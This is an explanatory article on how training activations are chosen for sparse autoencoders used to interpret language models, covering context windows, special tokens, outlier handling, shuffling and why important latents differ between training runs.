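# Which activations a sparse dictionary is trained on: token positions, context length, outliers and shuffling

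## How activations are collected to train a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to help interpret it. The individual numbers inside a language model rarely mean anything, so a sparse autoencoder rewrites each long list of them as a sum of a few reusable pieces, some of which have a plain meaning. For example, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a piece in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The full set of pieces is called a dictionary, and people often use the same word for the whole autoencoder.

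A dictionary is trained on a sample of activations. Choosing that sample means deciding which documents to use, which token positions to keep, how much preceding text to give the model, and how to handle extreme values.

### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a position, starting from zero, and many models expect a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at position zero. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the small model GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and passes it through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. After twelve layers, in the notation of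 a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, the total is

h₁₂ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn₁₂ + MLP₁₂)

where h₀ is the vector for the token itself. An activation is the vector at one position in one layer. It usually comes from the residual stream, though researchers also train dictionaries on the separate outputs of attention modules and MLPs.

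Position and context matter because of attention. In GPT-style models, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the activation for the word "bank" depends on all the text up to that point. The word has a different activation as the third token of a short note than it does three thousand tokens into a contract.

### What a dictionary computes

A dictionary takes an activation x and produces an approximation x̂ in two steps:

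z = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix E and the offset e give one raw score for each latent, a learned unit of the dictionary. There are more latents than numbers in x, often many times more. The rule σ sets most scores to zero, giving z. Each column of the decoder matrix D is one latent's direction. The approximation x̂ is a weighted sum of the active latents' directions, plus a constant offset b. Training adjusts E, e, D and b to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping few latents active.

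The main types of dictionary differ in how they enforce that sparsity. Suppose five latents receive the scores 5, 3, 1, 0.2 and −2 on some token.

The oldest of the four methods applies ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, and adds an L1 penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the sum of the active values. ReLU alone leaves four latents active here. The penalty pushes the weak ones towards zero during training, but it also shrinks the strong ones. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) cite this shrinkage as a reason to drop the penalty. Their TopK dictionaries keep only the k largest scores, which are 5 and 3 here when k = 2. Every token therefore gets the same number of latents, however much there is to represent.

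BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of tokens. If a second token in the batch has the scores 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, −1 and −3, an average limit of two latents per token keeps the four largest of the ten scores: 5, 3, 1 and 0.9. The first token gets three latents and the second gets one. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces this selection, so a token's latents no longer depend on the other tokens in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues estimate the threshold by averaging the smallest value kept in each batch over a number of batches.

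A JumpReLU dictionary gives each latent its own threshold and sets scores below it to zero. A threshold of 0.5 on all five latents would keep the scores 5, 3 and 1 unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) penalise the number of active latents instead of how strongly they activate. Because that number changes in jumps, it gives the thresholds no usable gradient, so the method estimates one from the activations in the batch whose scores are close to the threshold. In both BatchTopK and JumpReLU, then, the cutoff between active and inactive latents depends on the sampled activations, as do the latents' directions.

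Latents and features are different things, although many papers call both "features". *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a release of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses "latents" for the directions a dictionary has learned and "features" for the concepts the language model is supposed to represent. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the model's activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. Latents can miss such a structure. For example, a latent for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a latent specific to "short" includes part of its direction.

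Repeated training runs give a rough idea of how loosely a dictionary fits the language model's features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several dictionaries on identical activations, changing only the random seed. In five of their models, 47% to 63% of the latents had a close match in another run. The language model and its features were the same each time, so a good part of each dictionary depends on the random seed.

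### The pipeline

Collection starts with text, usually web pages, encyclopaedia articles or a sample of the model's own pretraining data. Delisle and Tan used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. Their recipe is convenient to follow because they describe every stage.

The next step is to cut the text into training windows, the stretches of consecutive tokens that the model processes together. Delisle and Tan processed each text entry separately and cut it off at 128 tokens. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same limit and pads shorter sequences. Truncation discards the rest of a long text. Splitting the text into consecutive windows would keep the rest, but the model would process each later window without the text before it.

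A long context window doesn't always contain long documents, either. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) took the first 256 tokens of each English Wikipedia article and packed these pieces together to fill the context window of Gemma 2 2B. A token near the end of the window therefore follows thousands of tokens, almost all from other articles.

The model then runs over the windows, and the researchers record its activations at the chosen layer. Some save all the activations to disk before training, as in the early study *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which needed only 5 to 50 million vectors. Lieberum and colleagues estimated that eight billion activations from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 TiB, but still found it more efficient to store them than to generate them again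 for every new dictionary. Other groups generate activations during training and discard them after use.

After the model runs, the activation vector at each token position is a candidate training example. *DLM-Scope* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which flattens the activations from B windows of T positions, with d numbers at each position, into a list of B × T vectors. Token order is not used after that, and the list doesn't record where each vector came from.

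Almost all recipes exclude activations at padding positions, which represent no text. Lieberum and colleagues also drop the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) and end-of-sequence tokens, whereas Delisle and Tan kept whatever special tokens the model adds by default. The BOS position is contentious because it often serves as an attention sink, a token that draws heavy attention whatever its content, and its activations can be far larger than those at other positions. Some recipes also discard some ordinary positions. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), on dictionaries that predict an MLP's output from its input, keeps only 512 random positions from each sequence.

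Researchers must decide how to handle extremely large activations because the loss squares the error. A vector ten times as long as the others, reconstructed with the same relative accuracy, adds a hundred times as much to the loss. Researchers may drop such vectors, subtract the mean, remove a dominant direction, or rescale. Lieberum and colleagues divide all activations by one fixed number, which leaves the hundredfold imbalance unchanged, but Gao and colleagues scale every activation to the same length, which removes it.

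The remaining vectors go into an activation buffer, which mixes vectors from many windows because neighbouring tokens in the same window tend to have similar activations. A perfect shuffle would require storing the activations of the entire dataset on disk. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses a buffer of one million tokens. The buffer in *Cross-Layer TopK* holds 163,840 entries, so at 512 per sequence it always contains entries from at least 320 sequences. Training draws 8,192 entries at random, then refills the buffer before the next draw.

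Each batch gives one estimate of the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the dictionary's parameters. Delisle and Tan trained for 20,000 steps, each on a batch of 4,096 activations drawn from a fixed pool of five million. That is about 82 million draws, so each activation was used about 16 times on average.

### How the sample shapes the latents

The quantity that training minimises is an average over the sampled activations. For N of them, the squared-error part of the gradient for the direction dᵢ of latent i is

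−(2/N) × the sum over n of zᵢ(xₙ) · (xₙ − x̂ₙ)

Each term multiplies the latent's activity on a token by the reconstruction error on that token, so it is zero where the latent is inactive. If no activation in the sample contains a given feature, no error points in that feature's direction and training doesn't turn any latent towards it. If the feature appears later in other text, the dictionary will reconstruct it only as far as existing latents happen to overlap with it.

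Features that appear less often get smaller gradients. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) finds that, for an isolated feature active with probability ρ, averaging over inputs multiplies the decoder gradient by ρ. A feature present on one token in ten thus gets a gradient a thousand times as large as one present on one token in ten thousand. The difference is smaller in practice because most of these recipes use the optimiser Adam, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, though rescaling can't help when the gradient is exactly zero.

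The ρ in this result is the feature's frequency in the sample, and every step of the pipeline can change it. A feature that needs a thousand tokens of preceding context has ρ = 0 in any sample from 128-token windows, even if it is common when people use the model. Experiments are needed to find out how many such features exist and whether latents learned from short windows respond to them anyway.

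The argument that a feature's rarity matters is stronger than the direct evidence for it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests dictionaries on artificial data with known features, reports that very rare features are hard to learn and very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction loss. Very few of the bird photographs in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) showed purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for that concept contained it. The paper attributes this to too little training signal, which is plausible but rests on a single case.

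More training data helps, though the usual scores can hide how much is still missing. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared budgets from 5 million tokens to a reference of 500 million. Reconstruction often came close to the reference on far smaller budgets, but the latents took longer to settle. For BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. A pool of five million activations contains about five examples of a feature that occurs once per million tokens, and training on the same pool sixteen times adds no new examples.

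### Dead latents

A latent is dead if it never activates. Nobody can check every possible text, so researchers count activations over a long sample. Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both call a latent dead if it doesn't activate for ten million tokens. Such a latent could still activate on text, or at positions, that the sample left out.

Dead latents waste capacity. Templeton and colleagues found that about 2% of latents were dead in a dictionary of one million, 35% at four million and 65% at 34 million. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) describes two ways for a latent to get stuck. Its score may be negative on every input, so that ReLU always removes it, or the score may be positive but never among the k largest. In both cases the encoder weights receive no gradient from the ordinary loss,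 so the latent can revive only if the rest of the dictionary changes. A latent whose positive scores are too low to rank may start to rank once other latents' scores fall. One whose scores are always negative has to wait until the offset that the dictionary subtracts from its input reaches the mean activation, which takes prohibitively long when that mean is large compared with the variation between tokens. Gao and colleagues add an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. Together with better encoder initialization, it reduced the dead share to 7% in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents.

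### Measuring what a dictionary misses

The usual score for reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. It divides the dictionary's mean squared error by the error of always guessing the mean activation x̄:

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

Zero means perfect reconstruction, and one means no improvement on the constant guess.

The score can be misleading when activations vary mostly in one direction. For example, the four activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) have a mean of (0, 0), and each lies at a squared distance of 100 + 1 = 101 from it. If a dictionary reproduces the first number perfectly but always returns zero for the second, its squared error is 1 on every activation, so its FVU is 1/101, just under 1%. By the usual score, it explains 99% of the variance even though it has lost the second number completely.

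Delisle and Tan separate the two parts. The first principal component, PC1, is the single direction along which activations vary most, here the first number. Its variance share w₁ is 100/101. Content FVU is the same ratio as before with PC1 removed from both the error and the variance, and in the example it is 1/1, or 100%. The scores are linked by

FVU = w₁ × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w₁) × (content FVU)

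When a dictionary rebuilds PC1 almost perfectly, the first term is close to zero and content FVU is about 1/(1 − w₁) times the reported FVU, or 101 times here. Real models can have similar numbers. In the middle layers of the ten language models that Delisle and Tan examined, PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. They attribute this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions.

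## What published dictionaries sampled

Training dictionaries for a whole language model takes a lot of computation. Lieberum and colleagues report that their Gemma 2 dictionaries took over 20% as much as training GPT-3. Researchers without those resources can download released dictionaries, but the latents depend on which activations someone else chose for training.

Several of these releases are suites, which cover many layers of a model with dictionaries of different sizes. Lieberum and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, covered every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) contains 256 dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. For comparison, Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI,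 used very short training windows for GPT-2 small and GPT-4, while Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, used much longer ones for the small Pythia models. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues trained dictionaries in pairs, on the input and the output of an MLP, with a penalty that makes each output latent depend on few input latents.

The table lists the settings from each group's description of data collection and training. A dash means that the description omits the value, although an appendix or the released code may include it.

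| Dictionaries | Window (tokens) | Positions kept | Scaling and extreme values | Shuffling | Text | Activations per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: GPT-2 small, GPT-4 | 64 | First position apparently kept | Each vector centred and scaled to length 1 | — | — | 40 billion for the largest |
| Lieberum and colleagues: Gemma 2 | — (1,024 in evaluation) | All except BOS, end-of-sequence and padding | One fixed factor | Buckets of about 1 million | Same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining text | 4, 8 or 16 billion |
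| He and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B | First 1,024 of each document | All except start and end tokens | One fixed factor | Buffer, refilled and reshuffled at intervals | SlimPajama | — |
| Farnik and colleagues: Pythia | 2,048 | — | — | Buffer of 32 batches | The Pile, without Books3 | 300 million |
| McDougall and colleagues: Gemma 3 | — | As for Gemma 2 | One fixed factor | As for Gemma 2 | Same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text; chat replies for instruction-tuned models | — |
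| *Qwen-Scope*: Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | — | — | Vectors of extreme length removed, cutoff not given | — | In-house pretraining data | — |

Gao and colleagues list no excluded tokens, but the latents they found in GPT-2 small show that they kept the first position in each window. In the dictionaries they examined, the third most frequently active latent was always one for the first position, and its large values, around 14.7, occurred only there. Such a latent is unlikely to form unless the sample contains first-position activations.

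Farnik and colleagues give their batch size as 4,096 sequences of 2,048 tokens. At that size, their 32-batch buffer would hold about 268 million activations, nearly 90% of those they trained on. They probably meant 4,096 tokens, the batch size that Lieberum and colleagues use. The buffer would then hold 131,072 activations, or 64 full sequences.

### Text and special tokens

Every group that describes its text mainly used the kind that language models are pretrained on. He and colleagues used SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, code, books, scientific papers and question-and-answer posts. Farnik and colleagues used the Pile, another public collection, but left out Books3 because of its copyrighted books, which also removed a source of very long documents. The Google and Qwen suites use company data, so outsiders can't check how many long documents it contains or whether a feature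 that seems missing from a dictionary was rare in its sample.

Dictionaries for instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to answer users, are sometimes trained on different text. McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had the matching Gemma model write replies. They then took the dictionaries for the corresponding base model, the version before instruction tuning, and trained them further on these conversations. They cite earlier Google DeepMind results in which dictionaries carried over from base to instruction-tuned models without many latents being replaced. The chat dictionaries therefore learned their latents from pretraining text first, and the further training only adjusted them.

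The Qwen suite includes one instruction-tuned model, Qwen3.5-27B. According to *Qwen-Scope*, this model's dictionaries were trained on pretraining data like the others, which may have included few or no conversations in the format the model processes in normal use.

These choices matter because people apply dictionaries to text quite different from what they were trained on. Google DeepMind (2025) promotes the Gemma 3 suite for studying jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and for finding mismatches between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state. Of the text used in the six recipes, the chat replies are the closest match to that material. But McDougall and colleagues don't say how long the replies were, and replies to single prompts are likely to be much shorter than the record of an agent working on a task for hours.

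The two groups that list their exclusions, Lieberum and colleagues and He and colleagues, both run the model with a start token and then discard the activation at that position. The model therefore processes the text as usual, and the start token still influences the remaining activations. McDougall and colleagues describe only their changes from the Gemma 2 recipe and mention no change to the exclusions, so the same ones presumably apply to Gemma 3.

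### Scaling and extreme values

He et al. multiply all activations from a given site by one factor, chosen so that their average length is 64, the square root of 4,096, the number of values in a Llama activation. This is meant to let the same training settings work at every layer, since typical lengths can differ greatly between layers. Lieberum et al. use a fixed factor for the same reason, and found that lengths varied by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites.

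Gao and colleagues subtract each activation vector's mean from its entries, then scale every vector to the same length. They believe that a main effect of the scaling is to reduce the weight of the first positions in a window, where activations are unusually long.

The Qwen Team removes the extreme vectors altogether. *Qwen-Scope* reports that these outliers were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, and especially at the first token of an input. It does not give the cutoff, which makes this the hardest setting in the table to reproduce. A high cutoff might remove only first tokens, while a lower one could also remove ordinary words, so users of the dictionaries cannot tell which tokens the sample lacks.

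### How many activations, from how many texts

The total number of training activations ranges from 300 million for each pair of Pythia dictionaries to 40 billion for the largest GPT-4 dictionary. These totals are hard to compare directly because larger dictionaries need more data. That GPT-4 dictionary has 16 million latents, so it was trained on about 2,500 activations per latent. Lieberum and colleagues used 16 billion activations for their dictionaries of about one million latents, or roughly 15,000 per latent, and 4 billion for those with 16,400 latents, or about 244,000 per latent.

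Gao and colleagues found that, on GPT-4, the number of tokens a dictionary needs before its error stops improving grows roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. Doubling the latents takes about 57% more tokens. They didn't have enough computing power to train the 16-million-latent dictionary to that point, so a feature's absence from it is weak evidence that GPT-4 lacks the feature, whatever the window length.

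A total can also count the same activation several times. Gao and colleagues trained some of their GPT-2 comparison dictionaries with eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens. Farnik and colleagues made a single pass over their tokens.

The number of separate windows differs far more than the number of activations. If every position is used, 40 billion activations from 64-token windows come from 625 million windows. The 300 million activations in the Pythia sample come from about 146,000 windows of 2,048 tokens. For a fixed number of activations, longer windows mean fewer different passages of text and more activations from the same passage, which makes shuffling more important.

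No source in the table reports shuffling the entire sample. An early public release, *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* (2023), drew batches from a buffer filled with a few thousand windows and refilled the buffer whenever it was half empty.

### Truncating and chunking documents

Samples with the same window length can contain different parts of a document. With a window of 1,024 tokens, truncating a 10,000-token document keeps the first 1,024 tokens and discards the rest. Chunking cuts the document into nine consecutive full windows and a remainder of 784 tokens, and the model processes each as a separate text. The token at position 5,000, which truncation discards, falls in the fifth of these windows, where it has 904 tokens before it instead of 5,000.

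Truncation gives exactly the activations the model would compute when reading the whole document from the beginning, because later tokens don't affect earlier activations in a GPT-style model. But it samples only the start of each document. From a scientific paper it takes the abstract and part of the introduction, and from a program it takes the import statements and the first few functions. Later material, such as proofs, reference lists and closing arguments, is included only if the document is short enough to fit.

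Chunking includes those later parts, but without the text before them. If a contract defines "the Supplier" on page one, a chunk from page ten lacks that definition, and the model's activations on it can differ from those it would produce given the full contract. A window cut from a random place in the document has the same problem.

Chunking therefore provides examples for a latent that could form for the typical wording of a paper's conclusion, while truncation provides very few. With a window of 1,024 tokens, neither method can produce a feature that depends on something the model read 5,000 tokens earlier.

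Of the six groups, only He and colleagues say which method they used. They truncate documents and put a start token at the beginning of each one. Truncation can change the mix of text as well as where in each document it comes from. A book of 100,000 tokens is about 333 times as long as a forum answer of 300 tokens, but only 3.4 times as long after truncation. He and colleagues kept SlimPajama's sub-collections in their original proportions, but if they matched those proportions before truncating, books and papers make up a much smaller share of the activations than of the original collection.

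Gao and colleagues and Farnik and colleagues both give a window length but don't say how they cut the text into windows. Gao and colleagues more likely took their 64-token windows from throughout each document, since windows taken only from the start would contain mostly titles and first sentences, but they don't confirm this. They treat the window length as a limitation and suggest that 64 tokens may be too few for GPT-4 to show its most interesting behaviour.

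### Compared with a 200,000-token transcript

Suppose someone uses a dictionary to monitor an AI agent with a 200,000-token transcript. The longest window in the table, 2,048 tokens, would cover about 1% of it. A sample truncated at 1,024 tokens, as for Llama, would cover about 0.5%, which might contain little more than the agent's instructions and first few actions.

Splitting such a transcript into windows of 2,048 tokens would produce 98 windows and leave nothing out. The token at position 150,000 would then have 496 tokens before it, instead of the 150,000 it has when the agent is running. The sampled activations would match those the agent produces in use only in the first window, which is the first 1% of the transcript. With 64-token windows, only the first 0.03% would match.

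This doesn't establish that a dictionary fails on the remaining 99%. Many activations depend mostly on the last few words, and a latent that learned to respond to an error message in a short window may respond equally well to one late in a transcript. The mismatch matters to the extent that the model's activations at position 150,000 contain something that the nearest 2,047 tokens can't produce.

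## How extreme activations distort a dictionary

Shorter training windows put more extreme activations in a sample, because many language models produce one at the first token of every window. Per million activations, 64-token windows contain sixteen times as many first tokens as 1,024-token windows. Even a few extreme activations can dominate the training loss and make a dictionary look far more accurate than it is.

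### Attention sinks and massive activations

An attention module consists of several heads, each of which gathers information from earlier positions by giving every position a weight. The weights must add up to one, so a head has to assign them even when no earlier token is relevant. In trained models, the weight then usually goes to an attention sink, a position whose content hardly affects the head's output.

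The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it, whereas the 500 positions before a token at position 500 cannot attend to that token. The first token has no earlier context, so its activation doesn't vary with context, and a BOS token has the same activation at the start of every text. This makes it easy for the early layers to mark the first token in a fixed way.

Earlier research that Delisle and Tan summarise traced massive activations to the MLPs of the early layers, which write very large values into a few coordinates. These values hardly depend on the text, and they draw attention to the tokens that carry them. In some models the values come from individual weights, and deleting one of those weights can severely damage the model.

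Delisle and Tan measured how much of the activation variance the first principal component (PC1) accounts for at each layer of Pythia-160M, which has twelve layers. PC1 accounted for 10% of the variance after the first layer, 59% after the third and 93% after the fourth. Its share stayed above 90% up to the eighth layer and fell to 45% after the eleventh. In three copies of the model with random weights, PC1 never accounted for more than about 5%, so the dominant direction develops during training.

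Removing the direction from the output of a single early MLP in Llama-3.1-8B raised the model's next-token prediction loss from 2.60 to 10.91 nats. Guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens would give about 11.8, so the edited model was almost useless. Removing a random direction instead left the loss at 2.60. Restoring the original PC1 value in the middle layer barely helped, which suggests that the layers in between depend on it. Removing the direction also broke Qwen-2.5-7B, but it had almost no effect on GPT-2 or the Gemma 2 models.

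Another edit replaced each token's PC1 value in the middle layer itself with the average over all tokens, which raised GPT-2's loss from 3.93 to 4.73 and Llama's from 2.60 to 4.61. Using the average for the token's position instead did not noticeably harm either model. So in these two models, almost all the information that later layers use from PC1 is the token's position, chiefly whether it comes first. In Qwen, the overall average raised the loss from 2.58 to 8.44, and the position average still raised it to 4.44. Massive activations in Qwen also occur at later positions, which presumably differ from text to text.

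### High-norm and dimension-level outliers

A massive activation makes the whole activation vector long, so the token becomes a high-norm outlier. Suppose the first vector in a 128-token window has length 50 and the other 127 have length 1. The first has a squared length of 50² = 2,500, while the squared lengths of the others add up to 127. The first token therefore accounts for 2,500/2,627, or about 95%, of the total squared length. Its share would be 71% in a window of 1,024 tokens and 55% in one of 2,048.

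This dilution also occurs in real models. When Delisle and Tan ran Pythia-160M on windows of different lengths, the first principal component explained 88% of the variance at 128 tokens, 67% at 512 and 33% at 2,049. The longest windows joined several texts, so the comparison isn't exact.

High-norm outliers are rare. With the cutoffs Delisle and Tan chose, outliers made up 1.4% of tokens in GPT-2, 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B. Their text entries averaged roughly 77 tokens after truncation, so GPT-2 had about one outlier per entry.

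A dimension-level outlier is a coordinate that is large at every token. For example, one coordinate might always lie between 999 and 1,001 while the others vary around zero. Every activation then has a length of about 1,000, so no token's activation is unusually long.

Variance measures distance from the mean, and subtracting the mean removes almost all of the constant 1,000, so a dimension-level outlier adds very little variance. A high-norm outlier adds a great deal because it lies far from the mean. Delisle and Tan subtract the mean before training, so the distortions they report come from high-norm tokens. Simon and colleagues study the constant offset, which has its effect before training begins.

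High-norm tokens can also create a constant offset when the mean is subtracted. In the 128-token example, the first token moves the mean by 50/128, or about 0.39, in its own direction. Subtracting that mean shifts all 127 ordinary activations by −0.39 in that direction, which is large for vectors of length 1. In four of the nineteen models that Simon and colleagues examined, a few very long vectors made the arithmetic mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median, a centre that extreme values barely affect. Two of the four were versions of ModernBERT, a language model that reads text in both directions.

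The offset can be much larger in Qwen-2.5-7B, where PC1 holds 99.9% of the activation variance and about 2% of tokens are high-norm outliers. If those tokens account for nearly all the variance along PC1, subtracting the mean leaves each ordinary token with an offset roughly four times as long as the rest of its vector.

### How latents tile a single direction

If an activation lies entirely along PC1 and has length 100, the simplest way to reconstruct it is with one latent that points along PC1 and activates at 100.

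Two latents that point 60 degrees away from PC1, one on each side, can also give a perfect reconstruction. Each direction has length 1, with a component of 0.5 along PC1 and one of 0.866 perpendicular to it. If both latents activate at 100, their components along PC1 add up to 100, while the perpendicular components, 86.6 and −86.6, cancel.

A space with thousands of dimensions has infinitely many possible sideways directions. If another training run learns a pair whose sideways direction is perpendicular to the first pair's, no latent in one pair resembles a latent in the other. The cosine similarity between latents from different pairs is only 0.25, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Delisle and Tan prove the general result and call latents that share PC1 in this way "tiles".

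TopK training doesn't favour the single latent. The loss contains only the reconstruction error, which is zero for both solutions, and both are well within a limit of 64 active latents. BatchTopK and JumpReLU don't favour it either, because they limit or penalise the number of active latents regardless of how strongly they activate.

An L1 penalty removes that freedom, at least in this simple case, because it is proportional to the sum of the activations, which is 100 for the single latent and 200 for the pair. A pair at angle θ to PC1 has a total activation 1/cos θ times that of one aligned latent. More generally, if latent directions have length 1, the total activation needed to reconstruct a vector is at least the vector's length, and equals it only if every active latent points exactly along the vector. The penalty therefore pushes latents towards PC1, although it also shrinks useful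 activations, as explained earlier.

Tiling also distorts ablation, a common way to measure a latent's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much worse the language model becomes. Zeroing one of the two tiles leaves the other's 50 along PC1 and 86.6 sideways, with nothing to cancel the sideways part. The error has length 100, the same as if both tiles were zeroed, and most of it points sideways, where the original activation had no component. Each tile can therefore look as important as the entire PC1 signal.

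### Important latents that differ between runs

To find out how common this is, Delisle and Tan trained TopK dictionaries on the middle layers of ten models: GPT-2, four Pythia models, two Llama 3.1 models, two Gemma 2 models and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each dictionary had four times as many latents as the activation had dimensions, with up to 64 active per token, and they used several random seeds per model, usually five. They then ranked the latents by how much zeroing each one raised the language model's loss, and checked whether the top 50 had a match in the other runs, defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

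In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 latents chosen at random. Qwen-2.5-7B and three of the Pythia models gave similar results, with 43.5 to 48 unmatched. The table covers the nine models with results reported for every measure, leaving out Llama-3.1-70B.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | FVU | Content FVU | Top 50 matched in another run | All latents matched |
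|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 6% | 48% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.4% | 14.1% | 5.5% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 25.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.9% | 22.7% | 6% | 63% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28.4% | 4% | 62% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.0% | 14.9% | 13% | 49% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% | 47.5% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 87% | 58% |
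| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 92% | 58% |

In the two Gemma models, where PC1 is weakest, the important latents were the most reproducible. One would expect this, since the model and the data should determine their directions most strongly. Across the ten models, the matching rate of the top 50 latents fell steeply as PC1's share of the variance rose, with a correlation of −0.93. Ten models, four of them from one family, are a small sample, but the same pattern appeared within a single model. In Pythia-1.4B, 8% of the top 50 had a match in the middle layer, where PC1 held 93% of the variance, and 96% had one in the last layer, where PC1 held 11%.

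The unmatched latents also have the geometry that the tiling account predicts. Latents almost perpendicular to PC1 recurred at the dictionary's normal rate, while those moderately aligned with it recurred at most 2.6% of the time. Each model had between 38 and 106 of these moderately aligned latents, or tiles. They made up about 1% of the active dictionary, but their share of the total importance was 2 to 66 times as large as their share of the latents. Five of the ten dictionaries contained one or two latents closely aligned with PC1, and these reappeared in every run.

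Delisle and Tan tested the cancellation by removing only the sideways part of each top-50 latent and leaving PC1 intact. In four of the models most affected, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latents. They also found that, for latents unusually aligned with PC1 in Qwen, the squared lengths of the sideways parts added up to 457 times the squared length of their sum. The ratio was about 1 for random sets of latents, which means their sideways parts did not cancel.

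However, the result depends on how importance is measured. A latent that normally activates strongly on the first token is never zero there, so zeroing it creates a state the dictionary doesn't normally produce. When the researchers instead replaced each nonzero activation with another nonzero value of the same latent, the matching rate of GPT-2's top 50 rose from 5.5% to 83%. Most of the instability in GPT-2 is therefore specific to ablations that can switch a latent off. The same replacement raised the rate to only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B and 52% in Qwen, so much of the instability remains in those models.

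The instability is also confined to the very top of the ranking. In every model in the table, the 300 most important latents had a higher matching rate than the whole dictionary. Removing PC1 before training made the top 50 far more reproducible but left the rate for all latents between 44% and 68%. Tiling explains why the highest-ranked latents change with the random seed, but not why a much larger number of other latents are unmatched.

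Researchers tend to look at the most important latents, for example when they trace how a model performs a task. In one test, a language model wrote a description of each latent from examples, and a second model used the description to predict where the latent would activate. GPT-2's 100 most important latents scored 0.47, compared with 0.75 for randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance. When the describing and predicting models swapped roles, the important latents scored 0.67 and the random ones 0.71, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In Llama-3.1-8B, the important latents scored slightly higher than the random ones.

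Another test picked five of the top 50 latents and changed their activations to try to make a model switch between "is" and "are". This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen, but it worked in about 65% of cases in Gemma-2-2B.

### Testing the role of the L1 penalty

If tiling persists because TopK does not penalize large activations, adding such a penalty should make the important latents more stable. Delisle and Tan added an L1 term to the TopK loss and trained five dictionaries on GPT-2 at each of four penalty strengths. At the strongest setting, the matching rate of the top 50 latents rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The average number of active latents fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and content FVU stayed at about 14%.

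This supports the idea that the loss function is responsible, but the dictionaries didn't converge on the solution in the two-latent example. The number of partially aligned latents rose from 65 per dictionary to 1,307, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. However, 72% of them now had a match in another run, up from 3%. The penalty made different runs settle on similar sets of latents, but it didn't reduce PC1 to a single latent. The simple theory may predict the stability better than the geometry because real activations carry other information alongside PC1.

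The benefit also depends on the training setup. In a separate GPT-2 experiment that clipped large gradients, the same penalty strength left only 53 latents alive, and the dictionary reconstructed essentially none of the variance outside PC1.

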